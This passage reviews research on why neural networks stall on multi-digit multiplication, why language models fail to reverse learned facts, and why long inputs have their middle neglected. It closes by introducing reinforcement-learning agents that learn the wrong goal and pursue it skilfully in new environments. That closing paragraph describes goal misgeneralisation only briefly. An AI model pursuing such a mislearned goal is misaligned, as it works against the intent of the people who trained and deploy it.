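Column 3 uses all eight input digits directly. Later columns add fewer products but still depend on every input digit through the carries. The leading digit is still easy to guess because a rough estimate is usually enough. For example, estimating a product as 4,700 × 2,900, or about 13.6 million, shows that its leading digit is 1.

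### Loss and gradient size for each digit

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The network read and wrote numbers from the last digit to the first, as in long multiplication. After training, it got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the whole products. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not improve either figure.

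Accuracy was just as low on the training examples, so this network never fitted its training data, whereas the image classifiers that relied on an easy cue did.

To find out where training stalled, Bai and colleagues tracked the loss on each digit of the answer during training, along with the gradient norm, the length of that loss's gradient, which measures how strongly the digit influences the weight updates. If the loss is high and the norm is close to zero, training has almost no signal for improving that digit. If both stay high, the digit keeps influencing the updates but its loss does not improve.

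The losses for columns 0, 1 and 7 fell almost to zero early in training, and their gradients then vanished. Column 2 followed later. The losses for columns 3 to 6 levelled off at high values, although these digits still produced gradients. A 12-layer model with eight heads per layer showed the same pattern and also got about 1% of the products right.

The size of the training set may help explain this order. The digit in column 0 depends on two input digits, whose 100 combinations each appear about 800 times in the training data. Column 1 depends on four input digits, whose 10,000 combinations each appear about eight times. Column 2 depends on six, and the data cover at most 8% of their million combinations. A network could nearly memorise columns 0 and 1, but from column 2 onwards it needs a general method.

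Bai and colleagues conclude that the network is stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it. The norm measures a gradient's size, not its direction, so large gradients from successive batches could still cancel out. In the appendix on the 12-layer model, Bai and colleagues write that the middle digits never receive "the right gradients", which describes the finding more accurately than "local optimum" does. They did not compare optimisers, so it remains open whether SGD or Muon would stall at the same point.

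### How a successful network stores partial products

The same two-layer architecture reached 100% accuracy when Bai and colleagues trained it with written steps and gradually removed them, as in the parity curriculum described earlier. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. The researchers removed eight more tokens of these steps with each pass through the data, until none were left.

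Two tests showed that the successful network used information that the network with ordinary training did not. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the score of each output digit moved. In the network with ordinary training, some input digits had too little influence on the answer's middle digits. They also fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to predict the total tₖ from each network's internal vectors. The probe was much more accurate on the successful network.

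The attention patterns suggest how that network works. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores the result in the vector at the current position. The second layer later collects these results. For example, column 2 needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. At the position of b₂, one first-layer head attends to a₁ and b₁ while another attends to a₀ and b₂. The pair a₂ and b₀ is available at the position of b₀. The digits needed for the carry are also available at earlier positions, such as a₁ and b₀ at the position of the answer's first digit.

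Each digit has ten possible values, so the weighted average that such a head outputs can take up to 100 values, and later parts of the network can convert each into the right product. Bai and colleagues reconstructed such a scheme for all eight columns. They inferred it mainly from where the heads attend and did not disable the heads to check that the answers depend on them. The bracket experiments showed that a head can look relevant without contributing to the answer.

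### An extra training target

If the network with ordinary training lacks the running totals, training it to produce them should help. Bai and colleagues added a second term, an auxiliary loss, to the usual loss on the digits:

L = L_digits + λ · average of (zₖ − tₖ)².

Here zₖ is a weighted sum of the output of a second-layer attention head at column k, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The extra term was applied to two of the four heads. In the example above, the network had to output the digit 0 in column 3 and also encode the total, 120. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It learned columns 0, 1 and 7 first, as before, then the remaining columns from the outside in, ending with column 5.

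A small calculation suggests why the total is a better target than the digit. Suppose we ignore the carry, all digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely, and a network uses only some of the four products in column 3.

| Products included | Chance that the best guess of the last digit is right | Squared error left on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% |
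| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The loss on the digit barely falls when the network includes another product, unless all the others are already in place. The squared error, by contrast, falls by the same amount with each product, so gradient descent can make steady progress. Parity is a more extreme case of the same difficulty, since knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the answer. A real network need not add products one at a time, so this is only a plausible explanation of the stall.

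The result shows that the two-layer architecture was large enough to multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly. Gradient descent can find weights that do this, but it did not find them when the loss covered only the answer's digits. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has a narrow use. Engineers can add the running totals as a target only if they already know the algorithm that the network is supposed to learn.

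### The dispute over number layout

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, where an output digit depends on input digits far away in the sequence. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, replies that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

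Wei's alternative represents two n-bit binary numbers as a grid with the product aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At every step, each value outside column 0 moves one row down and one column to the left, which brings products with the same place value together. In column 0, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the row below. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, column 0 starts as 1, 1, 0, 0. It becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, then 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 with the lowest bit first.

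A neural cellular automaton, a small convolutional network that repeatedly applies the same update to every cell based on its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, can learn this rule. Wei's version has 321 weights. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

This is a striking result, but several parts of the setup make the task easier than the one Bai and colleagues studied:

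- The grid already contains every digit product in its proper place, whereas the two-layer transformer had to learn which digits to pair.
- Training supplied the correct next grid for every step, which is more guidance than the auxiliary loss gives.
- The numbers were binary, and Wei expects decimal carries to need a more elaborate encoding.
- The number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, while a transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers.

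The layout is also neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The transformers that reached 99% and 100% in the experiments by Bai and colleagues received their numbers in a line. Wei cites another study in which a combination of training techniques, such as reversing the output and moving from short to long examples, raised transformers from 0% to 99.9% on five-digit products. On Wei's own grid, five other networks, including three transformers and the recurrent sequence model Mamba, failed on numbers longer than those in training.

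Wei reports that all five networks learned the single steps perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them. This is hard to reconcile with the design of two of the networks. One processes each cell separately, and one of the transformers receives no information about position, so neither can determine what a neighbouring cell contains. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about the layout.

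Wei's reply refutes the claim that multiplication needs long-range dependencies under every representation, but not the finding that a transformer trained on the digits of the answer stalls on the middle ones. Wei accepts that the dependency is real when a transformer reads numbers in a line, and attributes it jointly to the task, the representation and the architecture. This recasts the inductive bias as a mismatch between architecture and representation. The two papers also measured different failures, since Bai and colleagues' network failed at the length it had trained on, while Wei's comparison networks failed on longer numbers. Neither paper ran the most direct test, which would be to change the layout while keeping the network and the training signal fixed.

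### Current language models

Some large language models can now multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models ten solved examples and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7% and GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they could not control how each provider runs its model. The high scores show that the stall is not a permanent limit of transformers, but it is unclear what overcame it because these models differ from the two-layer network in size, data and training method.

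Small models still make many errors. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion weights, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right when it answered directly. Across all problem sizes, its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so it usually had the right magnitude. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly even or odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Bai and colleagues' successful network also separated even from odd digits internally, so the small model may have learned part of a similar representation. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this pattern.

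Longer numbers remain harder to multiply. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) defines arithmetic load as the total number of digits in both factors times the number of non-zero digits. Two four-digit factors without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, and two six-digit factors without zeros have a load of 12 × 12 = 144. In the models tested, accuracy fell steeply as load increased and was often close to zero above 100.

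*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025) updated in June 2026, gave much better results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all 35 questions correctly, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. The check does not show how much written reasoning or tools contributed, because it does not separate answers that used them from direct answers. No model solved the nine-digit product in the 2025 run, but the expected answer was wrong because of rounding.

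Evidence that tools help comes from addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on numbers of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% for all of them except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. A model with a tool still has to recognise which calculation it needs and enter a valid expression, as Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Call or Not to Call*.

Engineers have few ways to change the architecture or number representation of a pretrained language model. Ni (2026) concludes in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that techniques such as reversed digits and special position encodings help models trained from scratch but often cannot be applied to pretrained ones. Further training on varied numerical examples and support during inference have worked most consistently for pretrained models.

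## Facts learned in one direction only

The multiplication network stalled because its training target gave too little guidance on the middle digits. Language models can miss a far simpler step because their training objective never requires it. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer who or what B is. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

### The original experiment

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used facts about fictitious celebrities, which could not have been in any model's pretraining data. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these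 sentences, then asked about the one-way facts in both directions, using new wordings. The results below are for the largest version, which has 175 billion weights.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to scoring, since an exact match is harder to achieve for a description than for a name. In the reverse order, when given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This held for four sizes of GPT-3 with three seeds each. Changing the training settings, using a Llama model and enlarging the data set to 40,000 documents did not help either.

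The same study tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent, it named the child for only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the training text used, and GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private people. Llama models without such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child.

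### Models of 2025 and 2026

The failure still appears in newer models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a 2025 model with four billion weights, and found accuracy near 0% on reversed facts, even though they had included many other facts in both directions to show that the relations could be reversed.

Gemma-3 4B is small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the result may not hold for them. The problem may also be harder to detect in larger models, because their training text states well-known facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare in any collection of text. Good answers about famous people are therefore poor evidence that a model can reverse a fact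 that appeared only once or twice in its training text.

### A table of scores

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure to how gradient descent changes the weights. In the paper's simplest model, each token has its own row of scores, one for every token that could follow, and the softmax turns each row into probabilities.

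Suppose there are only four names and all scores start at zero, so each name has a 25% probability of following any name. The model trains on "Alice → Bob", where the arrow means "has the husband". With cross-entropy loss, a gradient step of size 1 adds 1 − p to the correct name's score and subtracts p from every other score in Alice's row, where p is the current probability of the name being updated. The table shows the scores after one step.

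| Given name | Score for Alice | Score for Bob | Score for Carol | Score for Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | **0.75** | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Bob | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that Bob follows Alice has risen from 25% to about 48%, and further steps move it towards 100%. The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the row for Bob, which training on this sentence does not change, so the probability of Alice stays at 25% however long training continues. Zhu and colleagues call this weight asymmetry.

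They prove a similar result for a transformer with one layer. The probability of the correct answer approaches 1 in the trained direction, while in the reverse direction it stays at or below 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every sentence has three tokens, one for each entity and one for the relation.
- The attention scores and the token-to-token scores each form a single matrix, which SGD trains directly from a start at zero.
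- The last token of the input does not attend to itself.
- The vocabulary is large, the learning rate lies within a certain range, and training lasts long enough.

In the simplified model, the last input token is the relation, and it cannot attend to itself. The prediction therefore depends only on the entity, regardless of whether the relation is "husband" or "wife", so the model cannot learn from other couples that the two relations are inverses.

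Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-type network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the missing direction of the 60 pairs, averaged over ten seeds. Its scores from one entity to the other were large in the trained direction and close to zero in the reverse.

### Recall that starts from names

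A rival explanation is that the model has learned the connection but cannot recall it from the cue in the question. Lin, Fu and colleagues (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the fictitious celebrities. They then gave each model a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from. The ranges cover the six models.

| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
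|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

When the facts gave the name first, the models could pick out the right name from the options but could not produce it. When the description came first, they could produce the name, but they picked it out little more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias in recall. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models mostly began with a name, even when the question gave a description. A model trained on facts with the name first can recall the description for each name in the options and compare it with the question. But if the description came first in training, starting from a name reverses the order the model learned.

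This account mostly complements weight asymmetry. Choosing among four names requires only the forward entries in the score table, with one lookup per option. Unlike the table alone, the bias explains why the models failed to use description-first facts that they could recall directly.

### Objectives that fill in blanks

Other researchers blame the left-to-right objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace part of the failure to it. Next-token prediction on "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to predict Bob from Alice, but not Alice from Bob. Training the model to fill in blanked-out words can teach both predictions.

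Coda-Forno and colleagues tested such objectives on the fictitious celebrities. BERT, which can attend to words on both sides of a blank, answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. For Gemma, they put a copy of the sentence with blanks in front of the full sentence and computed the loss only on the full one. Gemma kept its causal mask, but it could now use "Bob" from the copy to predict "Alice" at the start of the full sentence. It scored 45.0%, although this was the instruction-tuned version and the comparison with ordinary training used the base version. When the researchers never blanked out the first entity, both models scored 0%.

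Even the successful models seem to have used the blanks to learn a separate entry for the reverse question, rather than storing one fact that they could use in both directions. Their internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from certain other pairs of facts. A fact and its reverse could still be connected non-linearly.

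The reversal curse is weaker in masked diffusion language models, but still present. These models are trained to fill in blanks, and they generate text by filling in a fully blank sequence over several rounds. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, compared a one-layer masked diffusion model with a one-layer left-to-right model. In every training sequence, a lower-case letter came somewhere before its capital, with zeros in the other places. When the capital came first and the model had to predict the lower-case letter, the diffusion model was right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, and the left-to-right model was never right.

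Jeon and colleagues argue that the objective cannot be the whole explanation. Training on "(blank) is Bob" teaches the model to find Alice when the blank comes before Bob, but in the reversed question the blank comes after. In their one-layer model, Bob at position j adds

α · Y

to the score of Alice at a blank in position i. Y is the strength of the link from Bob to Alice, and α is the attention from position i to position j. If the position encoding affects only the attention, Y is the same on both sides, and what the model learned in one arrangement remains available in the other.

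They tested this by changing only the position encoding. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with learned position vectors added to the tokens, which make Y depend on position. It was 43.1% with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-dependent term to the attention scores. The objective was the same each time, so the architecture strongly affects how well a model can use a link in reverse. LLaDA, a large diffusion language model, behaved similarly to the one-layer model with RoPE. As it trained on parent–child facts in one direction, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below the forward one.

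### The identity bridge

Golovneva and colleagues reduced the curse by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it without reversed facts or changes to the architecture or objective. They added examples that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These examples change which solution gradient descent tends to reach, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

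A transformer stores its score table as the product of two weight matrices, so the table's entries do not change independently. In a simplified one-layer transformer, gradient descent with small steps tends towards a table that has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that fit the data. A reduced version with two names shows the effect. Each table lists the scores that the training examples require, and r is the score from Bob to Alice, which no example determines.

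| Forward fact only | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 0 | 1 |
| From Bob | r | 0 |

| With identity examples | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| From Alice | 1 | 1 |
| From Bob | r | 1 |

With the forward fact only, the singular values are 1 and |r|, so their sum is smallest at r = 0 and the model learns nothing about the reverse. With the identity examples, the sum for r up to 1 is

√((1 − r)² + 4).

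This is 2.24 at r = 0 but only 2 at r = 1, where the two rows are identical and the table needs one component instead of two. Gradient descent therefore fills in the reverse link, although no example required it. The relation must still distinguish husbands from wives, so the proof represents "wife" as the exact negative of "husband". It also fixes the attention so that the entity and the relation always count equally. If training changed each entry of the table separately, as in the example with four names, the identity examples would not help.

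Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion weights, on 100 invented couples and 100 invented parent-child pairs. Accuracy on reversed questions was about 0% with forward facts alone and about 50% with the identity bridge, averaged over three seeds.

The plain example "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in the language model. The version that worked was "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. This version resembles reversed data, because if the model internally treats "Alice's husband" as Bob, the example trains it to get from Bob to Alice through the word "wife". Its success is therefore weaker evidence for the nuclear-norm explanation than the one-layer experiments, in which the trained weights matched the prediction.

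The gain also depended heavily on name length and weight decay. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. It was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. Some of the remaining errors came from a shortcut in which the model repeated the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

### The part of the training setup responsible

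The best-supported cause of this error is next-token prediction on facts that appear in only one order. With its causal mask in place, Gemma could reverse many facts when training required it to predict the first entity from the second, but none when training never required this. The mask alone is therefore not the cause, and the model is able to express the reverse answer. The architecture affects how far a learned link carries over, through the position encoding and the way the weights combine. The optimiser's contribution is less clear, because the identity-bridge proof covers gradient descent, but Ma and colleagues trained Llama with AdamW, which can lead to different solutions.

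Making every link symmetric would be a poor remedy. Zhu and colleagues point out that a symmetric loss could teach a model to write "tall is John" after reading "John is tall". The model has to learn which relations have an inverse and what that inverse is called.

Even small models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three solved examples, then gave it each fact in one order and asked for it in the other. The smallest version, with 350 million weights, got at least 96% right in both directions. Both names are in the prompt, so attention can find one and copy the name beside it, whichever came first.

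A question about a stored fact gives the model only Bob's name, and the model predicts the answer from Bob's row of the table. The answer is in Bob's column, where Alice has the highest score, but to use the column the model would have to try every possible wife and check which one leads to Bob. Multiple-choice options reduce that search to four names, and a search tool that puts the original sentence into the prompt makes it unnecessary.

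## Why the middle of a long input is neglected

When a prompt contains the answer to a question, a language model does not have to recall it from its weights, but still has to find it. In 2023, models often failed to find answers in the middle of a long input. Some researchers attribute this position bias, a preference for information at certain places in the input, to the architecture, and according to one recent theory, it originates in the state of the network before training.

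### The curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage and found a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with no passages.

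A simpler task was to find the random string paired with a given key in a list of up to 300 pairs. Several models again did worst when the pair was in the middle, but Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. Stating the query both before and after the data made this task almost trivial but hardly changed the results on the Wikipedia passages. Models without instruction tuning also had a U-shaped curve, so instruction tuning did not create it. Encoder-decoder models, which read the input without a causal mask, were fairly insensitive to position on inputs no longer than those they were trained on, but had the same curve on longer ones.

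### Tests of newer models

Later results vary with the model, the task and the length of the input. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models were generally biased towards the most recent text. On long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start, so their curves were no longer U-shaped. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no weakness in the middle when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), the position of an instruction in a list had no consistent relation to how often models followed it.

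Some models still show the effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B was worse at predicting answers when the relevant text was 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Looking up a single fact is also an easy test. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes harder ones, such as MRCR v2, in which a model must reproduce a particular reply from a conversation containing several identical requests. The same paper warns that models may still use text in the middle of an input even when it is hard for them to use. *LooGLE v2* (2025) supports this with an experiment that cut text from the middle of each document and kept the beginning and end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 16.0 with 16,000 tokens and 24.2 with 128,000, so it must have used some of the restored text.

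### Influence in a network with random weights

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before training. Like the work on the function prior, the argument starts from random weights. A token's influence is how much a small change to its vector alters the output at the last position.

With random weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so each token attends almost equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the last token of a four-token input has drawn a quarter of its content from each token. In the second layer, it averages the first-layer outputs at all four positions. The first token contributed to all four outputs and the last token only to its own, so the tokens' shares of influence on the last token are, in order, 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%.

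For a long input, let x be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After H layers without residual connections, the influence is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!,

scaled so that the average over all positions is 1. With one layer it is 1 everywhere, and with two layers it is ln(1/x), which falls steadily towards the end.

Suppose that, through its residual connection, each layer keeps a share 1 − α of a token's own vector and takes the remaining share, α, from attention. The path that bypasses attention in all H layers leads only from the last token to itself, so it adds a spike of size (1 − α)^H at that token. With two layers and α = ½, the influence elsewhere is ½ + ¼ ln(1/x).

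| Position | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.01 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.65 |
| x = 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| x = 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Last token | no spike | no spike | spike with 25% of all influence |

In an input of 2,048 tokens, the last token then has about a thousand times as much influence as the token before it.

In a network with residual connections, the middle has more influence than Chowdhury's description of it as a "factorial dead zone" suggests, with influence of order 1/(H−1)!, because many paths pass through attention in only a few layers. With 24 layers and α = ½, the formula gives an influence of about 10⁻⁴ at x = 0.5, compared with about 10⁻²⁶ without residual connections. Over 24 layers, the spike contains 8% of the influence if α is 0.1 but only 0.000006% if α is 0.5, so it is large only if each layer's attention contributes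 little.

### The same network before and after training

To test the theory, Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between the measured and predicted influence was 0.99. It compares only the order of the positions, and a spike at one token out of 2,048 barely affects it, so it mainly confirms the decline from the start. A second measure, which compares whole profiles, also showed a close match.

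Removing the rotary position encoding (RoPE) hardly changed the profile, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. The profiles with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99. This reasoning does not apply to ALiBi, whose distance penalty makes attention favour recent tokens even when the weights are random.

Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaging over 200 documents. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times the lowest after. Training had spread the last token's advantage over the final 10% to 15% of the input. It had also created narrow peaks at informative places, such as the boundaries between unrelated excerpts Chowdhury had joined together. In a separate run of 100 training steps from random weights, such peaks appeared after about 50 steps, but the influence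 of the middle never rose.

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary pretraining does not overcome the initial bias. The measurements are compatible with this, but they do not show that the trained profile is left over from the untrained one. Training made the valley ten times deeper, so it must have added a further preference. Recent words are usually the best guide to the next word, so a network that started with a flat profile might also learn to favour them. Training such a network would be a more direct test, especially since the effect of starting weights can persist or vanish depending on the optimiser and its settings.

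Chowdhury's measure of influence is also less suitable for a trained network. It uses the gradient of the sum of the scores for all possible next tokens. This sum changes when every score rises by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same, and it misses changes in probability caused by raising one score and lowering another equally. This should not affect the shape of the profile when the weights are random, but it could after training.

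### Theories of trained networks

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant α with a value measured in each layer of a trained model. If a layer's input has length 10 and its attention adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, attention's share of the result is 2/12, or about 17%. The paper multiplies the layers together as Chowdhury does, but with attention patterns that reflect the model's position encoding.

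They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten models of 3 to 176 billion weights, using three collections of text. They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move along the input to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. On inputs of 256 tokens, the error was 9% of the input's length with the measured attention shares. It was 60% with the share fixed at one half in every layer, and 62% for a theory without residual connections, which puts almost all influence on the first token. The measured shares also gave the best predictions on inputs of 2,048 tokens.

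They also tested the theory by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. In all 24 comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the first and last tokens would rise or fall, although four of the measured changes were too small to be statistically clear.

The predictions for ALiBi models used no information about the content of the text, but those for RoPE models required attention patterns averaged over real text, because RoPE has no effect without content. The RoPE results therefore reflect both the architecture and what the model has learned. Even the ALiBi predictions use attention shares from trained models, so they do not establish what the architecture would do before training.

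*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) derives an exact equation for how each position's share of influence changes during an idealised training process with infinitely small steps. Whether the result is U-shaped depends on the weights, the data and the loss. For instance, if attention passes on no content and the loss counts all positions equally, every position has the same influence despite the causal mask. Residual connections alone preserve any emphasis the loss puts on the end of the input, but they do not create it.

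In all three theories, a causal mask can favour early tokens and residual connections can preserve the influence of late ones. The theories differ on how general the U-shape is. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that Chowdhury's formula gives a falling curve with a spike at one token, whereas trained models often have a broad rise towards the end. They attribute the broad rise partly to position encodings that favour recent tokens. They do not claim that every causal transformer has a U-shaped profile, and they give a three-token example in which the middle token has 84% of the influence.

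### Influence and retrieval accuracy

Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is different from retrieval accuracy, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues. An influence profile is an average over many texts, most of which contain no particular fact that the last token needs. The middle of an input can therefore have little influence on average, even if the model can retrieve a fact from there when a question requires it.

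A single attention layer shows how this can work. If all 2,048 tokens have the same score, each receives about 0.05% of the attention. If one token matches the query and its score is higher than the others by 10, it receives

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 2,047) ≈ 91%,

wherever it is in the input. Training can produce such a match because the same query and key weights apply at every position.

This also weakens Chowdhury's argument that models learn more slowly from the middle because its gradients are smaller. What a model learns from a fact at the start can help it find one in the middle. Next-token prediction also computes a loss at every position, so a token in the middle of the full input is the most recent one when the model predicts the token after it. The argument applies better to retrieving information from far back, which the model may need to do for only a small share of its predictions.

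### Changing the data, the objective or the position encoding

The clearest evidence that training can flatten the curve comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper called *Lost in the Middle*. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion weights from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

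After training on whole lists, all three models had nearly perfect recall at every position. Training on the last few words produced a preference for the end. Training on both tasks produced a U-shaped recall curve in the GPT-2 models, while the Llama model stayed nearly perfect. The causal mask and residual connections were the same throughout, so the differences between tasks came from what the training required. These lists are far shorter than the inputs on which language models have had trouble, so the experiment shows that training can overcome positional bias in principle, but not how much training a long input would need.

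Architecture still affected where models began their answers. Models trained on whole lists tended to begin with the first words, although any order was correct. A recurrent network did the same, but T5, an encoder-decoder model that reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere. In the transformers with a causal mask, the preference depended on attention sinks, early tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever their content. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the sinks, the preference for the start disappeared. Recall of the last few words did not change, but recall of whole lists became worse, so removing a position bias can also remove something the model uses.

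*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* found that the language model Hunyuan-A13B became substantially better at predicting answers from the middle of its input as it continued pretraining on long texts. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain how severe the earlier weakness was. The study does not show whether the model's influence profile also became flatter, or whether the model learned to retrieve facts despite an uneven one.

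There is less support so far for changing the objective. Huan and Yuan tried three changes in a small simulation with 48 positions, without training a transformer. Initially, average influence was 3.23 in the first fifth of the positions, 0.14 in the middle three fifths and 1.35 in the last fifth. Penalising the imbalance directly brought all three averages close to 1, but each position had its own adjustable strength, which a transformer with shared weights does not have. Giving more weight in the loss to positions with too little influence reduced the imbalance by only about 8%. The third change penalised differences in how strongly a small disturbance at each position showed up at the last token across the layers. It largely evened out the effects of these disturbances but not the influence, which still averaged 2.82 in the first fifth, 0.67 in the middle and 0.18 in the last fifth.

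Replacing one common position encoding with another does not seem to fix the neglect of the middle. MPT-30B-Instruct, which used ALiBi, had a U-shaped accuracy curve in 2023, and Herasimchyk and colleagues found U-shaped influence profiles in models with ALiBi and with RoPE. More targeted changes have worked better. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe encodings that work at several distance scales as effective in practice. Chowdhury cites a 2024 method that considerably improved the use of the middle by estimating the purely positional part of a model's attention and subtracting it.

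## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that acts in an environment such as a video game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Often several goals would earn the same reward in training. If the agent learns the wrong one, it may pursue it skilfully in new environments, which makes this error different from failing at the task.

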